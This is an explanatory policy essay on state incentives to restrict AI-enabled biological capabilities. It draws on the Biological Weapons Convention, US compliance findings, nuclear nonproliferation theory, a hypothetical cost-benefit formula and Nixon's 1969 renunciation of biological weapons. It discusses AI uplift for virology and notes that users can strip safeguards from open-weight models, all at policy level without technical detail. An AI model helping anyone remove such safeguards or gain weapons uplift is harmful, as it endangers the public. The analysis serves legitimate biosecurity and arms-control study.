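# State incentives to restrict the spread of AI-enabled biological capabilities

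## What are AI-enabled biological capabilities, and which states are said to have weapons programmes?

AI-enabled biological capabilities are things people can do in biology, or can do faster and with less training, because AI helps them. A researcher might use AI to design a protein that blocks a virus, predict what a mutation does to a gene, or work out why an experiment keeps failing. Most such work serves medicine, farming or basic science, but much of it is also dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Knowing how a microbe evades the immune system helps people make vaccines, but it could also help them make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or toxin prepared for hostile use.

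A government that worries about this can try to restrict access, for instance by keeping a model from some users or delaying its release. Whether it gains from this depends on the threats it faces and what it has to lose. The answer may differ between states with and without a biological weapons programme, meaning organised state work to develop or produce such weapons, but it is difficult to sort states into those two groups.

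### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task and take instructions in ordinary language. A biologist can ask one to summarise papers, suggest a procedure, write the code for an analysis or diagnose a failed experiment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The result is notable because people usually learn this kind of troubleshooting at the laboratory bench and not from books.

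Developers train biological AI tools on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, to produce outputs such as a predicted shape, a score for a mutation, or the sequence of a new molecule. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* sorts a database of these models by purpose. About half design proteins or drugs, and 13% deal with genetic modification. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus would spread. The United States and China account for most of the models, which makes them the main supplier states, meaning those whose companies and laboratories produce the capability.

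Many AI-generated proteins fail when a laboratory makes them, so candidates still need testing. Large biological models also perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) identifies the effects of viral mutations as a particular weakness. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction.) Smaller tools built for one task tend to do it better than the large models. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used a large biological model to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

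Running a biological AI tool usually takes skill in both biology and computing, because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the results. AI agents, general-purpose models set up to plan and operate other software, can now do part of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes two effects. Agents may lower the barrier to entry, letting people with less expertise do what specialists already could. They may also raise the ceiling of harm, by helping experts make something that would otherwise have been impractical. A government that mainly fears terrorists will care most about the first effect, while one that fears a rival's military laboratories has more reason to watch the second.

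### What open weights change

With a closed model, users send their requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training), run the model on their own machine and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot see how they use it or recall copies. The same features make open models valuable to share, because a hospital or university can adapt one to its own work without needing a foreign company's permission.

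Most biological AI tools are already open-weight. Toby Webster and colleagues, in a 2025 survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those high-misuse tools were fully open source. Another survey they cite, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards. Some developers do restrict access, as Google DeepMind does by letting only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein-design tool. But a state that wants to restrict biological AI tools would be starting after many of them had been released.

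### From idea to weapon

Broadly, using a biological weapon requires knowing what to make and how, obtaining the biological material and equipment, producing enough of the agent, and delivering it to a target in a form that still does harm.

AI helps most directly with knowledge. A general-purpose model can gather and explain scattered information, and a biological AI tool can contribute to design. For materials and production, AI mostly gives advice that a person still has to follow. Some experts argue that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out difficult procedures. Trials measuring how much AI helps have given mixed results. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to coordinate more of the work as laboratories become automated and take orders over the internet. Someone would still have to supply the physical goods, so proposed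 safeguards often include checks by companies that make DNA to order.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids and permits

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapon. Its secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, summarised the terms in a 2025 background paper for a United Nations conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. Under Article II, they must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III bars them from transferring such weapons or helping anyone else to get them, so members already have a legal duty not to assist proliferation, meaning the spread of a weapon, or of the ability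 to make it, to actors that lacked it.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans any agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing specific organisms. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, and a state may run a biodefence programme, meaning work to detect, prevent or treat disease caused by an attack. Article X also gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. A supplier state that restricts a useful AI model can expect other members to cite Article X in objection.

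The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 member states. Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists the eight states outside it: Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified it. The BWC binds only states. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* describes Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) as a partial remedy because it requires every state to keep biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

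No inspectorate enforces the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, which has an international organisation to implement it, the BWC has only a support unit, which members agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four. Members are supposed to report every year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks, biodefence work and past weapons work, but they have never filed more than 113 reports in a year. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Russia has made the only such complaint, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine. Talks on strengthening the treaty, including on verification, were in procedural deadlock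 at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

### Whom the United States accuses

Because there is no inspectorate to consult, outsiders rely heavily on what the US government publishes. US law requires a yearly report on which countries keep their arms control agreements. The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published in April 2025 and covering 2024.

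In it, a "violation" means the US government has determined that a state broke its obligations, and a "compliance concern" means the government has reason to think so but the facts or the law remain uncertain.

| State | US finding for 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" | Violation of Articles I and II |
| North Korea | "has an offensive BW program" | Violation of Articles I and II |
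| Iran | "has not abandoned its intention" to research and develop agents and toxins for offensive purposes | Compliance concern under Article I |
| China | Past activities "with potential BW applications" | Compliance concern under Article I; too little information to judge Article II |

The State Department assesses that the Russian government absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It cites costly renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons, and Russia's yearly BWC reports, which have never mentioned testing at military sites. It says North Korea has a dedicated national programme with the technical means to produce bacteria, viruses and toxins.

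The State Department is more tentative about Iran. It thinks Iran could turn legitimate research into a weapons capability if its leaders asked for one, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. The United States assesses that China had a weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China has never declared that programme, and the United States has no evidence that China got rid of it. The United States is also concerned about China's recent military research on toxins and biotechnology.

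AI comes up only in the biological findings on China, where the State Department writes in one sentence that China "probably is capable of" using public AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department had said China's military "is using artificial intelligence" in such research, which is a much stronger claim.

Readers outside government cannot fully check these findings, because some of the supporting material is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The list also changes. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2005 edition named Cuba and Syria as well as the present four. However, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of breaking the BWC, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin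 confirmed that a Soviet programme had existed. States that are not on the list may also have programmes. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Even if every US finding is right, the number of suspected states is small. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus write of "persistent problem actors" and see no general rush to build biological weapons, according to a summary of their article by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at a US weapons laboratory. States have struggled to find military uses for these weapons, and even being suspected of having them is politically damaging.

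### Denials and counter-accusations

Russia maintains that it ended the Soviet programme. Its foreign ministry responded to the 2021 edition by saying that the United States had no conclusive evidence and was making "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) asserts that China has always met its obligations. The ministry adds that China has reported every year since 1989 and wants a verification mechanism. Iran has told other members that it has no biodefence programme and has carried out only some defensive studies. North Korea filed a single report, in 1990, in which it said it had nothing relevant to declare.

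Russia also accuses the United States, claiming that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine did weapons work. It used that claim to help justify its 2022 invasion. Ukraine denies the claim, and the State Department says that all US activities in 2024 were consistent with the BWC.

The dispute intensified again on 12 June 2026, when the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), under Tulsi Gabbard, announced evidence of US funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) covers risky research, weak oversight and the danger that Russian forces might seize or damage a laboratory, but it does not allege a weapons programme. DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard Biolab Report Feeds Russian State Anti-Ukraine Media Narratives* documents how Russian state media nevertheless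 treated it as confirmation of one.

The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, replied that the evidence consisted of four slides, none of them from a finished intelligence assessment and two copied from a Russian briefing. The newsletter is openly hostile to Gabbard, but its main point does not depend on that hostility. Paying for a foreign public health laboratory is the sort of help that Article X encourages, and is not evidence of a weapons programme.

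### Why outsiders can rarely tell a weapons programme from biodefence

Much of the difficulty follows from Article I, under which the same work can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Researchers who want to protect soldiers against a pathogen have to grow it, study how it causes disease and test treatments against it. Researchers who want to use it as a weapon would begin with much the same work, using similar equipment and training. The US definition of a weapons programme also depends on purpose. It requires that leaders have approved the effort and intend it to produce agents for use or potential use as a weapon, neither of which can be seen in a satellite photograph.

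Some activities would be stronger evidence of a weapons programme, such as building devices to disperse an agent or training troops to use one. But a state may hide these activities or may not have reached them yet. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as easier to develop, transfer and conceal than other weapons of mass destruction. The US government says it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted medical and biodefence work from work that the BWC would prohibit.

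Sergiyev Posad shows how much allegations of weapons programmes rely on inference. The Pandora Report counts a new maximum-containment laboratory there as part of the modernisation of Russia's weapons programmes. A country with purely defensive plans might build the same laboratory. This one is suspicious because of the site's history and because Russia refuses to open it or to account for what the Soviet Union did there.

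AI is likely to make such judgements harder. A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine is useful to both vaccine makers and weapons designers, and it can be run without a special building. A supplier state deciding who may use its models therefore has to guess at the intentions of foreign laboratories, while foreign governments make the same guesses about the supplier's laboratories.

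## Why would a state want to stop a weapon from spreading?

Fear of attack is the obvious reason to stop a weapon from spreading, but states have had other reasons, and some have helped other countries arm. Most of the research concerns nuclear weapons, and for a long time scholars argued over whether their spread was good or bad for the world. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that "more may be better", because nuclear-armed states would be too cautious to fight each other. Pessimists thought that more weapons meant a higher chance of nuclear war. But a government deciding whether to restrict a weapon's spread also needs to know how that spread would affect its own position.

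### Which states lose most when others arm

*Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig, 2009) argues that the harm a state suffers when another country acquires nuclear weapons depends on its ability to project power, meaning to use its armed forces against that country. A state that could invade or bomb the country loses some of its freedom to do so. A state that never had that option loses little and may even gain, because the new weapons constrain stronger states more than weak ones.

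George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb*, the 2010 book in which Kroenig developed the theory, lists the harms to a strong state when another country acquires nuclear weapons. The strong state has to consider escalation before it intervenes anywhere near the new nuclear power, and its threats become less credible. The new nuclear power may start conflicts with its neighbours that draw in the strong state. Allies may doubt the strong state's protection, as Charles de Gaulle did when he wondered whether Washington would trade New York for Paris. Other countries may then want the weapon as well. Most of these harms are losses of influence, which a strong state would suffer even if nobody ever used the weapon.

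The theory also predicts which states will help others to arm. Kroenig studied "sensitive" nuclear assistance, meaning help with designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants to make that material. He expects it from states that cannot project power over the recipient, share an enemy with it, and can ignore pressure from a superpower. France met all three conditions when it helped Israel in the 1950s and 1960s, and their shared enemy was Nasser's Egypt. China and Pakistan both regarded India as an adversary, and China gave Pakistan weapon blueprints and 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Argentina, which was vulnerable to American pressure, considered selling Libya reprocessing facilities in 1985 but backed out when the United States objected.

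The Soviet Union fits this pattern less well. It could project power into China, yet it gave China sensitive nuclear help from 1958 to 1960 because it worried more about the United States at the time. By the late 1960s, it was considering an attack on China's new nuclear arsenal. So a state may spread a weapon when this hurts a rival enough, and may regret it within a decade.

Michael thinks that Kroenig gives too little weight to money. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan drew on firms and people in many countries, who cooperated for money even if Pakistan's government also saw a strategic benefit. The objection is stronger for AI, because private companies make many of the leading models and earn money by selling access to them. A government that would benefit from restricting access may have to impose the restrictions on firms that would lose revenue.

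A simpler theory, which Kroenig has tested against his own, is that states oppose weapons in the hands of enemies and worry less about friends having them. The record is mixed. The United States pressed Taiwan to give up its nuclear programme and tried to restrain Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, as the power-projection theory would predict. But Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, suspects that the United States would have pushed the last three harder if they had been less useful to it.

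Much of this may not carry over to biological weapons. A nuclear weapon constrains other states because they know or suspect that it exists, whereas a state that breaks the BWC has good reason to hide the violation. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection introduced by Paxton and Yassif (2024), Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that pathogens enhanced to cause pandemics spread too uncontrollably to be useful for attack or deterrence. If they are right, a strong state would lose less influence from the spread of such weapons than from the spread of nuclear weapons, but it would still have to fear a deliberate or accidental outbreak.

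### How rivals came to cooperate against newcomers

Kroenig's theory explains why one strong state would object to proliferation, but restricting it often requires suppliers to act together, even when they are enemies. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a Watson Institute summary of work by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes how the superpowers competed in the 1950s to share nuclear technology with friendly states. The superpowers soon worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear help to weapons.

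By the early 1960s, the US government expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, that eight more countries might have them by 1973, with others to follow as costs fell. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built them, but the wider spread he forecast did not happen, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

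Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, attribute much of this to collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. They combine two older accounts of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most countries accept because they would rather have no nuclear weapons than live among nuclear-armed neighbours. In the other, it is a cartel in which the superpowers force everyone else to go without. Using a game-theoretic model, Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty depends on both willing compliance and coercion. A few states want the weapon whatever the others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, but this is feasible only if most countries comply willingly.

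The superpowers had to cooperate because enforcement is expensive and because neither wanted to restrain its own allies while the other let its allies arm. Coe and Vaynman tested the model with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries stayed out of the treaty or broke it. The results supported the model, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty system substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

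Historians dispute why the superpowers came to support limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman point to trouble within the alliances, since France and China became harder to manage once they had nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti, in the forum edited by Maddux, finds this too narrow. He says the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the decisive change came when each superpower could destroy the other and both needed a stable Europe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar view from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The earlier Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, had failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

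If Nuti is right, rivals will agree on restriction when each feels exposed to the danger. Contagious disease may make them feel exposed more easily than nuclear weapons did, because an outbreak can reach a powerful country without a missile. However, the nuclear case involved two dominant suppliers. Macdonald asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a supplier cartel, more sellers enter the market and compete. Kroenig gives some reason for hope, since China once favoured nuclear proliferation to poorer countries but came to oppose it as its own power grew.

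### The shared interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this history to AI and propose treating rival states and terrorists differently. They expect states to deter each other from trying to dominate through AI, because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. This kind of deterrence works by influencing an opponent's intentions, and it requires an opponent with something to lose. They propose limiting terrorists' capabilities instead, through controls on chips, on trained models and on what the models will help with. They argue that all nations have an interest in such limits, however much they distrust each other.

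This argument avoids much of the difficulty in Kroenig's theory. When a state gets a nuclear weapon, some countries lose influence and others gain it, so they disagree about whether to stop that state. A terrorist group with a biological weapon endangers strong and weak countries alike. Michael made this point about nuclear terrorism, adding that a weak state might collapse after losing one or two major cities. A weak state therefore has reason to support keeping such weapons from terrorists, even if it would not mind another government having them.

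States share an interest in restriction, but probably not equally. A government that sponsors armed groups, or that thinks terrorists will always attack other countries, will value restriction less. Some experts in the United States and China, the two leading supplier states, see common ground. In Hass and Edelman (2026), *From Geneva*, a participant in seven years of unofficial US-China talks discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks, though people in such talks do not speak for their governments.

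### How far AI resembles fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares controls on AI chips to controls on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. The comparison has some basis, since a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison because an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get without them. Smugglers have moved many advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. People can also copy a leaked or published model without limit, which is impossible with uranium.

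Fissile material also helps inspectors tell peaceful work from weapons work. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), note that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so a supplier can sell reactor fuel on condition that the buyer does neither. They slightly overstate the case when they say these processes have no peaceful purpose, since France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, but inspectors at least know which plants to watch. No comparable process separates peaceful from military work in AI, and hardly any does in biology. Tristan Volpe, in the collection introduced by Paxton and Yassif, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable arms control, partly because the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart and partly because civilian and military users both depend on it.

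Nuclear weapons also have a clearer threshold than AI. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how others treat it. The AI Frontiers essay argues that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no single point at which a control has failed. In a discussion of more advanced AI, the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that rivals may also misjudge each other's progress.

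These objections count more against the proposed method than against the motive. States could share an interest in keeping terrorists from AI-enabled weapons even if AI were nothing like uranium. The differences between the two suggest that restriction will usually delay or narrow access and seldom prevent it completely. AI Frontiers makes the same point about export controls, which give a country time before others catch up. A delay can be worth having if the country uses it, for example to build defences.

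### Restriction against terrorists, against rivals and against everyone

People often discuss "non-proliferation" as if it were one policy, but its effects depend on whom a state shuts out.

Restrictions aimed at non-state actors leave the capability with governments and legitimate laboratories, including those in rival countries. A developer might use trusted access, giving sensitive functions only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The nearest nuclear equivalent is guarding material against theft. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, also writing in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, think that limits on resources and expertise can stop non-state actors, but that states are much harder to stop this way because they have far more of both.

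States restrict rivals' access to a weapon to keep a lead over them. A supplier state might refuse to sell a model to another country's institutions while its own military and companies keep using it. The NPT is partly similar, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members agree to forgo them. Critics object to the same inequality in plans for a club of advanced AI states, which Hatz notes could divide the world into those with access and those without.

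A state that restricts a capability for everyone also restricts itself. Governments might agree that no developer will train models for a particular dangerous task, or that nobody, including soldiers, will use models for it. The BWC places the same kind of restriction on biological weapons themselves.

One measure can do more than one of these things. If a supplier blocks a whole country to stop terrorists there, it also shuts out that country's hospitals and government. The government will probably see the measure as an attempt to hold it back. The Baruch Plan met that suspicion even though it offered international control. A developer cannot choose who uses an open-weight model, so its main options are to withhold the model from everyone outside or to remove the dangerous capability before release. Removing the capability may also make the model less useful for medicine.

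### Working out the net gain

A simple formula helps to keep these considerations apart:

net gain = (p0 − p1)H + A − C − W

Here p0 is the chance of a biological attack over some period without the restriction, and p1 is the chance with it. H is the harm an attack would do to the state, so (p0 − p1)H is the harm the state can expect to avoid. A is the advantage the state keeps over rivals. C covers civil losses, such as slower medical research and lost sales, and enforcement costs, such as checking users. W is what the access the state gives up would be worth to its own weapons programme.

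Only the first term is about attacks. The loss of influence that Kroenig describes belongs in A, which can be negative because a state that restricts a technology gives up the chance to constrain an enemy by sharing it. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that states are more likely to share sensitive technology when doing so would constrain an enemy.

Suppose two supplier states are alike except that one has a biological weapons programme. The numbers in this example are hypothetical and only show how the formula works. An attack would cost either state $1 trillion, counting both deaths and economic losses. Without restriction, the chance of an attack over the next ten years is 3%.

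W is always zero for the state without a programme. If it restricts access for non-state actors and the chance of attack falls by one percentage point to 2%, it avoids an expected loss of 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. Rivals keep their access, so A is zero. After costs of $4 billion, the state gains $6 billion.

If the supplier shuts out rival states instead, the chance of attack might fall only to 2.8%, because those states can develop their own models and terrorists can still use the supplier's. That reduction is worth $2 billion. The supplier also gains a $3 billion advantage over its rivals, but the restriction costs it $6 billion, so it ends up $1 billion worse off. Shutting out everyone might cut the chance to 1.5%, worth $15 billion, but cost $11 billion because the supplier's own scientists lose a useful tool, for a net gain of $4 billion.

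Suppose the weapons scientists in the state with a programme value access to the models at $8 billion. The first two policies let them keep using the models, so the results of those policies don't change. Restricting everyone's access removes that $8 billion benefit, which turns a gain of $4 billion into a loss of $4 billion.

| Restriction against | Expected harm avoided, (p0 − p1)H | A | C | Net gain without a programme | W with a programme | Net gain with a programme |
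|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors | 10 | 0 | 4 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Rival states | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Everyone | 15 | 0 | 11 | +4 | 8 | −4 |

*Hypothetical figures, in billions of dollars.*

In this example, having a programme makes no difference to whether a state should want to keep terrorists out. The programme matters only when the restriction applies to the state's own laboratories. A policy aimed at terrorists could also affect those laboratories, for instance if an international body had to approve every user and asked a military institute what it was working on. W would then rise above zero, and the state might resist the checks even though it agreed with their purpose.

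Small changes in the inputs can reverse the results. Restricting non-state actors' access has to lower the chance of attack by more than 0.4 percentage points to cover its $4 billion cost, so a government that thinks AI adds little to the danger would be right to refuse it. Restricting rivals' access is worthwhile once A exceeds $4 billion. People disagree widely about A. Sullivan and Feldman, cited in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, think the case for denying China advanced chips depends heavily on how soon AI might far surpass human abilities.

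W is uncertain too. In the example, the state with a programme would still gain from a restriction that applied to everyone if it valued the access at less than $4 billion. Curran and Eyal's argument implies that W should be close to zero for pandemic weapons, and the United States presumably thought its biological weapons were worth little when it renounced them in 1969. But a government's policy depends on how much its leaders value the programme, and they may misjudge its value or listen too much to the people who run it.

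The formula also assumes that governments can roughly estimate the probability of an attack. Alex John London argues in Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that claims about surprising new AI abilities can undermine this assumption, because leaders no longer know which outcomes to consider, let alone how likely they are. Some will then stop weighing expected costs and benefits and try to avoid the worst case. That might lead one government to accept expensive restrictions and another to start a weapons programme in case its rivals already have one.

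## What did states gain from restricting biological weapons before AI?

Richard Nixon inherited a large biological weapons programme when he became US president in January 1969, and he renounced it that November. No treaty required him to, and the Soviet Union had offered nothing in return. If a strong state gains when a cheap weapon stays rare, his officials had good reason to say so in the papers they wrote for him.

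### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. During that time he toured Fort Detrick, where the Army made biological weapons, and learned that their attraction was that they cost less than nuclear ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (2019), this struck him as illogical, because making mass destruction cheaper would put the United States in more danger. He came to think that the United States, as the richest country in the world, should want war to stay too expensive for other countries.

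Biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear ones but still expensive. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson said that the American programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff. He also said that the papers submitted to Nixon prominently featured his argument that the United States, which had nuclear weapons and so did not need biological ones, was pioneering weapons that would let many other states, and even non-state groups, destroy it. He added that he never met Nixon and does not know what the president's motives were.

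The declassified papers only partly support this account. In October 1969, the president's National Security Council staff summarised the options, noting that biological agents were relatively inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. Their case against the weapons was that they were hard to control, unpredictable and slow to take effect, and would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They did not argue that the United States should stop so that others would not follow. They thought the political consequences of keeping a full capability "would be unacceptable", and every agency except possibly the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping one. Limiting the programme to defensive research was also the only option that would let the United States support a British draft treaty, which became the basis of the BWC.

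Outside experts gave similar advice to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Slater (1969), a letter to Kissinger from the president of the Salk Institute, reported on a meeting of 29 participants that Meselson had co-chaired. The group thought that biological agents would "add nothing to our nuclear deterrent". The letter also warns that an American advantage might be temporary, but that warning is about the use of tear gas in Vietnam. Chemical weapons were easy to make, so future enemies could use them against American troops, who were usually more concentrated than their opponents.

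Meselson says officials did not dismiss biological weapons as ineffective. Tests in the Pacific in 1968 had suggested that the weapons could kill people over large areas. This is compatible with the staff's doubts, since a deadly weapon can still be of little use to a commander who cannot predict where its effects will end. The staff also thought that the United States would be unlikely to detect a secret biological attack or identify the attackers. This weakens nuclear deterrence against such an attack, because a country cannot retaliate against an unknown enemy. Even a nuclear power therefore has a reason to care how many others have biological weapons, though the staff did not draw that conclusion.

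Public opinion also mattered. Papers collected in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected growing criticism of the programmes. The Vietnam War was already fuelling that criticism. Nixon's science adviser urged him to publicise a renunciation widely. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, "couldn't have gotten" such an agreement.

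On the evening of the announcement, Meselson called Kissinger and asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together, but the notes of the call do not show that the paper's argument about cheap weapons had changed anyone's mind.

Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* recorded the president's decisions on 25 November 1969, including support for the British draft. Nixon extended the renunciation of biological weapons to toxins the following February. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index to the declassified papers, describes the National Security Council's November meeting as focused on chemical weapons, which suggests that the decision on biological weapons was fairly easy.

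Nixon's policy on chemical weapons helps show how much the fear of cheap weapons mattered in his decision on biological ones. Poorer countries could make chemical weapons too, yet the United States promised only not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones, and kept a stockpile for retaliation. The Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe, and American officials could imagine a war there in which both sides used them. Both kinds of weapon were cheap, but the United States gave up only the one for which it had no military use. In the earlier formula, W was close to zero for biological weapons, and the United States gave up very little by restricting them. The episode does not show that a state would give up a weapon it valued to keep others from getting it.

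It is also hard to know how much the renunciation slowed the spread of biological weapons, because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. Meselson believes that many countries would have had vigorous programmes if the United States had continued, and that it could hardly have asked them to stop while running its own. Destroying the US stocks did not remove the knowledge that was already public. Meselson points out that books and articles had described the programme, and that when the government ended the work, it announced which agents and munitions it had developed.

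### Do biological weapons substitute for nuclear ones?

Meselson's argument implies that biological weapons appeal most to countries without nuclear weapons. People often express this idea by calling chemical and biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb". Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested it statistically in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, using data on when each country pursued or possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. They estimated how having or seeking one kind of weapon changed a country's chance of starting to pursue another in any given year, controlling for wealth, alliances, treaty membership, shared borders and domestic unrest.

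Horowitz and Narang report their results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a country is twice as likely to start pursuing a weapon in a given year as an otherwise similar one, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as likely. States pursuing one kind of weapon tended to pursue the others too. A state pursuing chemical weapons was about 20 times as likely to start pursuing biological ones. But the ratio for states that already had nuclear weapons was almost zero. Horowitz and Narang concluded that a state that acquires nuclear weapons loses interest in chemical and biological weapons, and sometimes gives them up.

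Poor Toulabi's doctoral thesis, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2021), offers a simpler explanation for that near-zero ratio. In Horowitz and Narang's data, five of the nine nuclear states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and South Africa) already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones. The statistical model left these states out of the comparison because they could not start a programme they already had. Several of them kept both kinds of weapon for years.

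Poor Toulabi also found that the file used for the statistics differed from the published tables and omitted some countries. Many entries in the data rested on American accusations, often repeated from one publication to the next. Horowitz and Narang list Libya as having biological weapons activity from 1988 to 2000, but British and American inspectors later found that the suspected programme had never existed. Poor Toulabi counts six states that possessed biological weapons between 1945 and 2000, while Horowitz and Narang count eleven.

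He then ran the same models with his own data, keeping Horowitz and Narang's entries for the few countries whose status he could not determine.

| Characteristic of the state | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | Almost 0† | 1.99 |
| Is pursuing nuclear weapons | 1.99 | 1.65 |
| Has a nuclear-armed ally | 0.58 | 0.41† |
| Belongs to the BWC | 0.94 | 0.21† |

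*Hazard ratios for starting to pursue biological weapons, with controls. † = statistically significant at the 5% level.*

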